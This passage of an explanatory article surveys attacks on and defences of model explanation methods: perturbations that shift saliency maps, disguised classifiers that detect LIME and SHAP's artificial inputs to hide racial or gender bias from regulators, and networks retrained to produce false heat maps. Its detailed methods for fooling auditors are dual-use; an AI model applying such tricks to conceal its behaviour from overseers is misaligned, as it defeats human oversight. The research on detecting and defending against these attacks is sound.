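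Every altered image kept its label, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. The false maps closely matched their targets for all six methods. The attack on the input gradient worked about as well on three other networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121), and the attack on LRP also worked on CIFAR-10's small photographs. These attacks require access to the network's weights, but Baniecki and Biecek list later ones that don't.

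### How a small step turns the gradient

Suppose a model has only two features, which serve as the coordinates of a map, with the model's output as the height of the land. The gradient at any point is the direction in which the output rises fastest. A contour line connects points with the same output, and the gradient is always at right angles to it. An attacker who wants to keep the output constant has to move along a contour. This changes the gradient's direction only where the contour bends, and the sharper the bend, the more the direction changes over a short step.

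Curvature measures how sharply a line bends. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, and someone who walks a distance s along it turns through an angle of s/r. If the radius is 0.01, walking less than 0.016 is enough for a quarter turn.

Many image networks have contours with corners, where the curvature is infinite, because they are built from units called ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z), so it switches abruptly from flat to sloping. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the output of these networks as made of linear pieces, with a gradient that is constant on each piece and jumps where two pieces meet.

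A model with a single ReLU is enough to show this:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

This model outputs the larger of its two features. At the point (0.50, 0.49), the output is 0.50 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first feature gets all the credit. Changing each feature by 0.01, to (0.49, 0.50), leaves the output at exactly 0.50, but the gradient becomes (0, 1) and the second feature gets all the credit. If its path starts at (0, 0), Integrated Gradients also flips, from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5), because the path to each point doesn't cross the line where the two features are equal.

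Rounding off the corner prevents the jump. A common smooth replacement for the ReLU is the softplus function, ln(1 + exp(βz))/β, which gets closer to the ReLU as β increases. In the example it gives these gradients:

| Version of the model | Gradient at (0.50, 0.49) | Gradient at (0.49, 0.50) | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 50° |
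| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 5.7° |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 0.6° |

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a general limit for softplus networks. Let h be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let p and q be two nearby inputs with the same output. Then

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λₘₐₓ|·d(p, q) ≤ β·C·d(p, q)

Here d(p, q) is the length of the shortest route from p to q on which the output stays constant, λₘₐₓ is the largest curvature in the area, and C depends on the network's weights. In the example with β = 10, the largest curvature is about 7.1 and the distance is about 0.014, so the limit is 0.10, which matches the actual change to two decimal places. For a deep network the limit will usually be much looser. The limit guarantees that explanations are stable where curvature is low, but it doesn't prove that an attack will succeed where curvature is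 high, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

The number of features also matters. For a small change δ, the gradient changes by roughly Hδ, where H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives with respect to the input. (For a linear model H is zero, which is why no noise could alter the gradient (1, 2) of the two-weight model.) Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a model that applies one curved function to a weighted sum of its features. If an attacker changes each feature by ε, with the same sign as its weight, the relative change in the gradient is proportional to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the weights are equal and the weight vector has length 1, that sum is the square root of the number of features. It is 1.4 for two features and 388 for the 150,528 values in a colour image 224 pixels square, so tiny changes can add up to a large effect. In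 this model all the attributions grow or shrink together, so the attacker would need a more complex network to move the bright region. But the researchers found that the smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack, as expected from this analysis.

### Lowering the curvature

The remedy that needs the least computation follows from the bound. Dombrowski and colleagues leave the network unchanged for prediction and replace its ReLUs with softplus functions only when they compute the heat map. A β of about 1 worked well and approximately restored the original heat map. Attackers who knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed map were much less successful. Computing the smoothed map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

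The drawback is that the heat map then describes a slightly different network. In the two-feature example, the second feature has no effect at (0.90, 0.10) until it rises to 0.90, so the true gradient is (1, 0). The softplus version with β = 1 gives (0.69, 0.31). It is harder to manipulate partly because it responds less sharply than the model to which feature is larger.

One can avoid this mismatch by training a smoother network in the first place. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derived a simpler bound that also covers small changes in output. The gradient can change by at most the largest size of H times the length of the path between the two images. They reduced H in three ways: with softplus units, with a penalty on large weights, and with a penalty on H itself. Computing H exactly takes one backward pass per input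 value, so they estimated its size from random vectors v, using

‖H‖² = E[‖Hv‖²]

They then added faint random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images and measured the correlation between the heat maps before and after:

| Network | Input gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| With all three measures | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

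All five methods improved, but random noise is a weaker test than a deliberate attack. Accuracy also fell when the researchers pushed any of the three measures too far. The measures require retraining the network, which an outside auditor usually can't do. Exact penalties on H remain impractical for images, and *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) used one only on three tabular datasets. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) notes that such penalties reduce curvature only at the points where training applies them. Its method instead limits the curvature of each layer, which lowered the curvature of the whole network without reducing training accuracy.

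### Averaging several heat maps

SmoothGrad also smooths out corners, because it averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. If the noise in the two-feature example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the second feature is larger in about 47% of the copies of (0.50, 0.49), so the average gradient is (0.53, 0.47). After the attack, the average is (0.47, 0.53). Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a network with one layer, averaging over infinitely many copies with a suitable kind of noise gives exactly the softplus gradient. On deeper networks the two methods gave similar protection, but SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes.

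Another option is to average the heat maps of different methods, which Baniecki and Biecek describe as a 2020 proposal by Rieger and Hansen. Averaging works because the attacker has usually targeted only one method. If one of four heat maps is completely false, it contributes only a quarter of the average. This requires no retraining, but the analyst has to run every method. The protection is weaker if the methods are similar, since an attack on one gradient method can fool others. An attacker who knows how the average is computed could also target it directly.

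### Heat maps with guarantees

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better one. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore provide a guarantee for individual pixels. Their method makes 100 noisy copies of an image and computes a heat map for each. In each map it marks the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. If a pixel's mark is the same in a large enough majority of the maps, the method certifies it, and otherwise it abstains. The guarantee then covers every change to the image up to a total size of

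R = σ·Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the strength of the noise, τ is the required majority and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 75%, R is 0.10. Because the method works from a sample of copies, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

A radius of 0.10 is very small. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 8 brightness levels in 1,000 pixels, so a radius of 0.10 allows less than one level in each. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by a single level would make a total change of about 1.5, or 15 times the certified radius. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 levels.

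Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five networks. When they computed heat maps at the level of single pixels, they could certify almost none of the pixels for the input gradient or Integrated Gradients. The best methods overall were LRP and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes. The researchers also found that a heat map can be stable but useless. In the last layer of one network, the gradient produced nearly the same grid pattern regardless of the noise, so a high share of its pixels could be certified, but it located objects no better than chance.

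Wang and Jia's guarantee in *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) instead concerns explanation-preserving attacks, which change the label but not the explanation. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) showed that such attacks are feasible, so an analyst can't conclude from a stable explanation that the decision is sound.

EnsembleSHAP works only with models that vote. From a text of d words, the system repeatedly keeps a random selection of k words, hides the rest and asks a base model for a label. The most common label wins. The attribution of word i is

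αᵢ = (1/d)·Pr(a selection gets the winning label, given that it contains word i)

Suppose a review has 100 words and each selection keeps 20. An attacker who changes one word can influence only the 20% of votes that come from selections containing it. To change the result, the attacker has to win many of those votes, and each vote won raises the changed word's attribution. From this, Wang and Jia prove a minimum number of changed words that must appear among the top-ranked ones. The minimum rises if the explanation lists more words and falls if the attacker can change more words.

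They also planted backdoors in a classifier of film reviews. The five top-ranked words included 89% of the trigger words on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values, which they computed on the base model to save time. The explanation takes about 0.03 seconds because it reuses the votes, but the voting requires 1,000 runs of the base model per text, and the certificates used 10,000. The guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of model or noise that changes the explanation but not the label.

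### Moving the heat maps of CLIP

Most of this research used networks that only classify images. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked three versions of CLIP, which matches images with text. CLIP turns an image and each candidate caption into lists of numbers and picks the caption whose numbers are most similar to the image's. To make a heat map, the researchers compared the numbers for each patch of the image with those for a word. Their attack made the patches' numbers resemble those for a different word while keeping the numbers for the whole image close to those for the original caption. In one example the label stayed "bench", but the heat map shifted towards the ground.

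They measured the overlap between the most important patches before and after the attack by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical.

| Dataset | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MS-COCO | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Flickr30k | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

These shifts are smaller than the paper's wording suggests. If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.45 means that 62% of the top patches stayed in the top set, and 0.87 means that 93% did. The attack therefore changed the heat maps moderately on ImageNet and MS-COCO and little on Flickr30k. Noise made for one version of CLIP also affected the others, though usually less.

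The predicted probabilities changed by at most 0.004 on ImageNet and by 0.000, to three decimals, on the other two datasets. This is weaker evidence of a stable prediction than it seems, because in a comparison on two images, ordinary attacks that changed the label moved the probabilities by only 0.001 to 0.006. The new attack kept the label on both images. Another test casts some doubt on how the new attack works. When Babadi and Karimipour removed the part designed to move the heat map, the overlap fell from 0.79 to 0.72, so the heat map moved more without that part, although they describe the opposite.

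Still, the result shows a weakness that has little to do with curvature. CLIP's label depends on the numbers for the whole image, while this kind of heat map depends on the numbers for single patches. An attacker can therefore change the patch numbers, and with them the heat map, while keeping the whole-image numbers nearly fixed.

### Can a fragile explanation be correct?

Ghorbani and colleagues raised an objection to reading their results as a failure of explanation methods. A gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes in one particular input. The attacked image is a different input from the original, and its gradient is correct for that image. On this view, the heat map changes because the network is fragile, even though the explanation method works properly.

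This is true of the two-feature model, where only the first feature affects the output at (0.50, 0.49) and only the second does at (0.49, 0.50). There is also evidence that ordinary networks cause some of the trouble. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs, produces cleaner heat maps with fewer bright pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (October 2026) traces this to a hidden penalty in the training that favours gradients with few large values.

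Making a model's labels robust doesn't reliably make its explanations robust. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026) found that adversarial training can make heat maps less stable under the kind of changes these attacks use, which preserve the prediction. Adding a step that smooths the network's internal feature maps improved stability, and people rated the resulting explanations more highly. Ghorbani and colleagues had already compared the directions in which 1,000 CIFAR-10 images were most vulnerable to label changes and to heat map changes, and concluded that the two kinds of fragility can be independent.

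The attack's effect also depends on the choice of explanation. Suppose we explain the same two-feature model and images with Shapley values, counting a missing feature as 0. At (0.50, 0.49), the output is 0.50 with only the first feature, 0.49 with only the second and 0.50 with both, so the Shapley values are 0.255 and 0.245. After the attack they are 0.245 and 0.255. Both explanations are correct about what they measure, but this one barely changes because it measures the effect of removing a whole feature.

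A doctor choosing a biopsy site probably cares more about the second kind of effect. She wants to know whether the tissue in the bright region led to the diagnosis, and a correct gradient doesn't tell her that. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (March 2026) notes that even a very stable heat map can point to a misleading region, so stability alone doesn't tell her either. She could instead cover the region and run the network again. If the diagnosis stays the same, the region was not necessary for it.

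Covering a region of the image and computing Shapley values are vulnerable, however, to anyone who controls the model, because both use inputs that may not resemble real data, such as a scan with a grey patch.

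## The COMPAS experiment: a classifier that hid its use of race from LIME and SHAP

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that decided by race or gender alone, then disguised them so that LIME and SHAP mostly attributed the decisions to harmless features. They imagined a company that wants to use a biased model for bail, parole or credit decisions. A regulator can submit inputs and read the outputs, and will probably reject the model if the explanations reveal the bias. The company can disguise its model without touching the regulator's software or data, because it only needs to know that LIME and SHAP test a model mostly on artificial inputs that don't describe real people.

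### Real people and artificial ones

On tabular data, LIME creates neighbours of a person's row by adding random noise to every column. SHAP replaces some of the row's values with values from background rows (whoever chooses these rows can also shift the SHAP values of a model that hasn't been manipulated). Many of the resulting inputs don't resemble real data.

The company can therefore train a detector to tell real inputs from artificial ones. The disguised model applies the biased rule to inputs the detector classifies as real and a harmless rule to the rest.

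Here is an example with invented numbers. Race is 1 for African-American defendants and 0 for everyone else, and the biased rule predicts high risk if race is above 0.5. The harmless rule predicts high risk if a "cover" column, which the company filled by flipping coins, is above 0.5. The first two rows are real defendants with the same record. The other four are artificial neighbours that LIME might create for the first defendant.

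| Input (invented) | Race | Cover column | Earlier convictions | Biased rule | Disguised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First defendant | 1 | 0 | 2 | High | High |
| Second defendant | 0 | 0 | 2 | Low | Low |
| Neighbour A | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 | High | High |
| Neighbour B | 1.3 | −0.2 | 1.7 | High | Low |
| Neighbour C | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.6 | Low | High |
| Neighbour D | 0.3 | −0.2 | 2.1 | Low | Low |

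The detector can easily tell synthetic rows from real ones, because no real defendant has a race of 1.3 or −0.6 convictions. Both models give the same predictions for the two real defendants, rating one "high" and the other "low" because of race. LIME fits a linear formula to a model's outputs for the four neighbours, here with "high" counted as 1, "low" as 0, and the neighbours weighted equally for simplicity. For the biased rule, the formula race − 0.3 fits perfectly, so race gets a weight of 1 and the other columns get 0. For the disguised model, cover + 0.2 fits perfectly, so the cover column gets a weight of 1 and race gets 0.

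The second formula correctly describes the model's behaviour on the neighbours. It is wrong about the defendant because the model follows a different rule for real people.

### Three datasets and three biased rules

COMPAS is a commercial score that courts in some US states use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica collected data on defendants and their scores. Slack and colleagues used this data but wrote their own rules, so the experiment doesn't show how the commercial software works.

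| Dataset | Rows | Biased rule | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida | High risk if African-American | One or two random columns |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | High crime unless the share of white residents is above average | One or two random columns |
| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | Good customer if male | Loan payments as a share of income |

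When there were two random columns, the harmless rule depended on whether exactly one of them was 1. The researchers set aside 10% of each dataset for testing.

For the undisguised rules, both methods ranked race or gender first. The next table gives the share of test cases in which the disguise removed it from first place:

| Dataset | LIME, one cover feature | LIME, two | SHAP, one | SHAP, two |
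|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | Nearly all | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | Nearly all | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | – | 85% | – |

With one cover column, LIME ranked race first for none of the COMPAS defendants, and SHAP for only 16%. In one LIME explanation, race's weight went from −0.42 to 0, and the cover column's went from 0 to 0.42.

The paper's introduction overstates the result by saying that neither method flagged the sensitive feature as important in any test case. A regulator who used SHAP to explain the classifier's predictions for 50 COMPAS defendants would still see race ranked first for about eight of them, which should be enough to start an investigation.

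Disguising a model from SHAP also made it less biased. The models built to fool LIME matched the biased rules in every test case, while those built to fool SHAP matched them in 91% of cases for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime. For that last dataset, the harmless rule was a coin flip, which agrees with the biased rule about half the time. The detector must therefore have classified roughly half of the real communities as artificial, so the perfect score for SHAP in the table came from a model that often didn't use race.

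A simple count of outcomes by race would have exposed the COMPAS model without any explanations, because the model was meant to label every African-American defendant high-risk and nobody else. Explanations matter more when the groups' outcomes differ less and the difference could have several causes, but Slack and colleagues tested only extreme rules.

### Why SHAP was harder to fool

LIME's formula only has to fit the neighbours, nearly all of which are artificial. SHAP's attributions, however, must add up to the difference between the output for the real person and the average output for the background rows. The output for the real person comes from the biased rule, so some of that rule's effect remains in the explanation.

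Suppose a table has ten columns, including the cover column, and the detector recognises every artificial input. An African-American defendant has a 0 in the cover column. The model outputs 1 for the real defendant and 0.5 on average for the background rows, because the cover column is random. SHAP adds the defendant's values one at a time, in every possible order. Unless the cover value comes last, adding it drops the output to 0, where it stays until the last value completes the defendant's real row and the output jumps to 1. Race comes last in a tenth of the orders, so it gets 0.1, as does each of the other eight ordinary columns. The cover column gets −0.4, the largest attribution in absolute size.

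With two cover columns among the ten, the same calculation gives each of them −0.15 if the harmless rule again predicts "low", while race still gets 0.1. A few detector mistakes could then rank race first, which may be why the success rate on COMPAS fell from 84% to 67%. Slack and colleagues likewise attributed the drop to the requirement that attributions add up, which tends to spread credit over several features when no single one stands out.

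LIME's artificial inputs are also easier to detect than SHAP's, which keep part of a real person's data. Carmichael and Scheirer later rebuilt the disguised models in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022). Their detectors were 99% accurate on LIME's inputs but only 71% to 85% on SHAP's.

Slack and colleagues varied the quality of the detector, which they measured by its F1 score. This score combines the share of flagged inputs that are artificial with the share of artificial inputs that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The attack had little effect on LIME when the detector was poor, but LIME became very vulnerable once the score passed 0.8. SHAP began to miss race at about 0.45 but got worse only gradually, and hiding race from it completely required a very accurate detector.

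Changing LIME's neighbourhood width or SHAP's number of background rows did not help the regulator, but switching methods sometimes did. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, while models built to fool SHAP fooled LIME to varying degrees. A regulator therefore gains some advantage by not announcing which method she will use.

### Making the artificial people realistic

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy from July 2026, still describes LIME and SHAP as vulnerable to this attack because they use unrealistic inputs. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) proposes a new explanation method and tests it on the same three datasets with the same set-up.

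One remedy is to make the artificial inputs so realistic that a detector can't recognise them. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, trained data generators on the real rows and used their output in place of LIME's noise and SHAP's background rows. The best generator was built from random decision trees, which capture some of the dependencies between columns. These are the shares of test cases in which race or gender ranked first for a disguised model with one cover feature:

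| Method and inputs | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, usual inputs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIME, realistic inputs | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LIME, realistic inputs, and the model's owner trained the detector on them | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| SHAP, usual inputs | 43% | 10% | 18% |
| SHAP, realistic inputs | 93% | 28% | 24% |
| SHAP, realistic inputs, and the model's owner trained the detector on them | 20% | 0% | 0% |

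Realistic inputs worked very well for LIME on two of the datasets, even against an owner who was prepared for them. SHAP improved less, and an owner with the same generator could undo the improvement. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect this is because SHAP still combines values from different rows, which can produce an unrealistic person even if each row is realistic. With the usual inputs, SHAP ranked race first for 43% of the COMPAS cases, compared with 16% in the original experiment, so its results seem to depend on details of the set-up.

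LIME's complete failure on Communities and Crime is probably due to the dataset's 100 closely connected columns. For example, the population shares of different ethnic groups have to add up to 100%. A generator that gets such a relationship slightly wrong produces rows that a detector can recognise.

In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) kept SHAP's real background rows but gave more weight to those resembling the person whose prediction was being explained. The weight falls with distance by the formula LIME uses for its neighbours, where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Mixing two similar people is more likely to produce a realistic third, and detectors did become much worse at recognising the mixtures. The researchers repeated the COMPAS attack and explained ten randomly chosen defendants with σ = 0.5. The cover column had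 no effect on the explanations, and race got a larger share of the credit than in ordinary SHAP.

Ten defendants is a small sample, and the method explains only why a person's output differs from that of similar people, not from that of the whole population. If σ is so small that all the similar people are of the same race, swapping their race values changes nothing and race receives no attribution, even if it determines every decision. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions for a range of neighbourhood sizes, which would help a regulator notice this.

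### Testing for a disguise

Carmichael and Scheirer instead used the artificial inputs to catch the owner. If a model applies the same rule to every input, an artificial person should usually get the same output as the real people most like them. With a disguised model, the outputs often differ. In the invented example, neighbour B is closer to the first defendant than to the second, but the model labels B low-risk.

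Their test needs a sample of real rows, which the regulator collects herself. For each input, it finds the 15 nearest rows in the sample and compares the model's outputs. Let d₁ be the distance to the farthest of the 15 with the same output as the input, and d₂ the distance to the farthest with the other output. The input's score is

s = d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

The score is 1 if all 15 neighbours have the same output as the input and 0 if none does. The test then compares real and artificial inputs by taking the difference between the areas under the cumulative curves of their scores. This difference is roughly the average score of the real inputs minus that of the artificial ones. A large difference suggests that the model follows a different rule for artificial inputs.

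| Dataset | LIME, undisguised | LIME, disguised | SHAP, undisguised | SHAP, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

With the right threshold, the test caught every disguised model without a false alarm. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked. For LIME, it had to be between 0.11 and 0.12, because the undisguised COMPAS model scored 0.11 and the disguised crime models scored 0.12. Those scores varied by about 0.01 between runs, and Carmichael and Scheirer knew which models were disguised when they reported the range. A regulator testing one unfamiliar model would not know where to set the threshold, so the LIME result is much weaker than its perfect detection rate suggests.

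The undisguised models in the table were just as racist or sexist as the disguised ones. The test detects only concealment, so the regulator still needs an explanation to find out what the owner concealed. To get one, Carmichael and Scheirer discarded artificial inputs with low scores, replaced them with new ones and recomputed the explanations. On COMPAS, the results were close to those for the undisguised model. In one of the crime experiments with LIME, the method made race more prominent as the second-ranked feature but didn't restore it to first.

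The test worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS data, but realistic samples can be expensive to collect. The regulator also has to send the model many artificial inputs, slowly enough that the owner doesn't become suspicious. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test the case of an owner who uses the disguise only occasionally. In August 2026, Kumar and Kasyap's *Crushing the Evidence* reported hiding a feature from attributions on four tabular datasets with a method this test misses.

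### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

LIME withstands poor detectors, and SHAP degrades slowly against good ones. To combine these strengths, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiplied the two methods' attributions for each feature. They closely reproduced the original COMPAS results, then tested the combined method. Its accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and declined gradually after that.

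The comparison favours the new method because Chauhan and colleagues used detectors built for LIME or SHAP. They acknowledge that a fair test would need a detector built for the combination. Multiplying the two explanations also causes problems. If LIME gives race a weight of exactly 0, as in the example from the original experiment, the product is 0 no matter how much credit SHAP gives it. And because two negative numbers have a positive product, the sign of the product doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. A regulator who put the two explanations side by side would avoid both problems, and a strong disagreement between them would be a reason to look closer.

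### What realistic inputs cost

The strictest way to keep inputs realistic is to fill in a person's missing values only with values that plausibly go with the known ones. For Shapley values, this means averaging over people who share the known features instead of over all background rows. The model's owner can't influence these explanations through the model's behaviour on combinations of features that no real person would have. But as with the marginal plot, a feature the model never uses can get credit because it is correlated with one the model does use.

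Suppose a model's output is simply x₁, and a second feature x₂ has a correlation of ρ with it. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and follow a normal distribution. If we know only x₂, the expected output is ρx₂, because x₂ is a clue to x₁. If we already know x₁, then x₂ adds nothing. The Shapley value averages the two cases:

φ₂ = ½·ρx₂ + ½·0 = ½·ρx₂

For a person with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the unused feature gets an attribution of 0.45 and the one that determines the output gets 0.55. Ordinary SHAP, which ignores the correlation, correctly gives them 0 and 1.

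The effect also appears in real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but the realistic version of the Shapley values still gave it credit because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference.

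In an audit for racial bias, this could lead to a false accusation. If the model used only earlier convictions, and these were correlated with race in the data, race would also appear to influence its predictions. Likewise, a model that used only race would appear to rely partly on convictions.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue that the extra credit is useful because ordinary Shapley values can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute. If a bank removed race from its data but kept features that together reveal it, ordinary SHAP would give race no credit, while the realistic version could show the connection.

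Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between ordinary Shapley values and the realistic version depends on the question. They simulated loan applicants who tried to lower their predicted risk of default by setting the features with the highest attributions to average values. Ordinary Shapley values helped the applicants far more, because changing a feature that the model doesn't use has no effect on its output. Another test was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000 candidates, that determined a simulated response to a drug. The realistic version found more of these genes, because the model had often used only one gene from a correlated group.

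A regulator may need to know both whether a model uses race and whether it uses a proxy for race. For the first question, ordinary SHAP is the better tool if the model isn't designed to hide its use of race, but it is also the tool that Slack and colleagues fooled.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, proposed a compromise that mixes values from different people, as ordinary SHAP does, but averages only over mixtures that a classifier judges realistic. This protects against manipulation outside the region of real data, and they found it much less sensitive to correlations than the stricter version. Correlations must still have some effect, because fixing a feature the model does not use still influences which values of the other features count as realistic. The regulator also needs a classifier that recognises unrealistic people about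 as well as the owner's detector does. If it accepts mixtures that the detector catches, the disguised model can still apply the harmless rule to them.

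## Neural networks retrained to produce false heat maps

The disguised bail models worked because LIME and SHAP test a model on invented people. The input gradient, LRP and Grad-CAM instead compute a heat map at the real input, but a developer who controls the weights can still manipulate the result. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three well-known image networks until their heat maps became misleading, even on photographs not used in the retraining. The networks lost at most about three percentage points of accuracy.

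Heo and colleagues imagined a developer who discovers that an income-prediction model relies on race. Instead of fixing the model, the developer retrains it until the explanation looks fair, then submits it to the regulator. Heo and colleagues tried this on a standard dataset of adults' incomes. LRP gave race and sex a lot of importance before the retraining but not after it, and the accuracy was essentially the same.

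### Training for accuracy and a chosen heat map

Heo and colleagues added a second term to the usual training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ·(explanation loss)

The explanation loss is low when the heat maps look the way the developer wants, and λ sets how much this loss counts. An attacker who uses invisible noise has to compute it separately for each image, but the retrained weights apply to every image the network processes from then on.

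The researchers started from finished versions of VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 and continued training them on ImageNet photographs. One attack made the heat maps highlight the border of the picture. Another lowered the scores of the pixels that had been most important, and a third moved the centre of brightness. They aimed each attack at either Grad-CAM or LRP, which they computed at a late layer, and set a threshold for success in each case. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on 10,000 test photographs:

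| Attack | Target method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the border | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Highlight the border | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Lower the top pixels | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Lower the top pixels | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Move the centre | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Move the centre | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
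| *Accuracy before retraining* | | 72.4% | 76.1% | 74.4% |
| *Accuracy after retraining* | | 70.4–72.1% | 73.0–74.7% | 72.3–73.7% |

A more ambitious attack was meant to swap the explanations of two classes. In collages containing both elephants and fire engines, the heat map for "elephant" would highlight the fire engines, and vice versa. Against LRP on VGG19, this worked about 95% of the time for both classes. Against Grad-CAM, it worked for 76% of the elephant maps and 88% of the fire-engine maps on ResNet50, but for only 1% of the elephant maps and 70% of the fire-engine maps on VGG19. It almost never worked on DenseNet121.

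### Two columns that are always equal

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explained why a developer has so much freedom to change heat maps. Their idea fits in a table with two columns, x₁ and x₃, that are equal in every real row. (The name x₂ belonged to the mark in the poisoned table.) Compare these two models:

f = x₁

f′ = x₁ − (x₁ − x₃) = x₃

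The bracketed term is zero on every real row, so f and f′ give the same output there, and no accuracy test on real data can distinguish them. But the gradient with respect to (x₁, x₃) is (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for f′, so all the credit moves from x₁ to x₃.

The developer can also choose any model of the form (1 − λ)x₁ + λx₃. It gives the same outputs for every number λ, and its gradient is (1 − λ, λ). If λ = 10, the gradient is (−9, 10). Training on real rows can't determine λ, just as it couldn't determine the second weight in the poisoned table before the attacker added any rows.

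A gradient computed at a real row therefore depends on unrealistic inputs. It measures how the model's output would change if x₁ changed slightly while x₃ stayed the same, which never happens in real data.

Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves loans mostly by gender. Its model adds 0.9 times gender (1 for men and −1 for women) to 0.1 times income, and converts the sum to a probability. The bank then adds a column for taxes, which are always exactly 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000·(0.4·income − taxes) to the sum. This extra term is zero for every real applicant, so nobody's decision changes. The gradient changes enormously:

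| Gradient of the sum | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Altered model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |

Gender's share of the total, ignoring signs, falls from 90% to less than 0.1%. An analyst would conclude that the bank decides by income and taxes. (The applicants were synthetic, because the licences of the two real credit datasets the researchers first used didn't allow them to publish the results.)

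This bank would be easy to catch. If someone raised an applicant's taxes by 0.01 without changing the income, the sum would fall by 10, while the difference between a man and a woman is only 1.8. The altered model would also make absurd decisions whenever the tax column contained a small error. Real columns are rarely exact multiples of each other, so a real bank would have to use a much smaller factor. Images give the developer more freedom to alter the model because they have many more features.

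### The general theorem

Suppose the inputs have D features, and the region of real data is a smooth surface with only d dimensions, where d is much smaller than D. (A sheet of paper in a room is a surface with d = 2 and D = 3.) Let g be a model whose slopes are bounded, and let t be the heat map that the developer wants. Scale all attributions to lie between −½ and ½. Anders and colleagues proved that another model g′ then exists such that, for every x in the region of real data,

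g′(x) = g(x) and (1/D)·Σ (hᵢ(x) − tᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D

where h is the heat map of g′.

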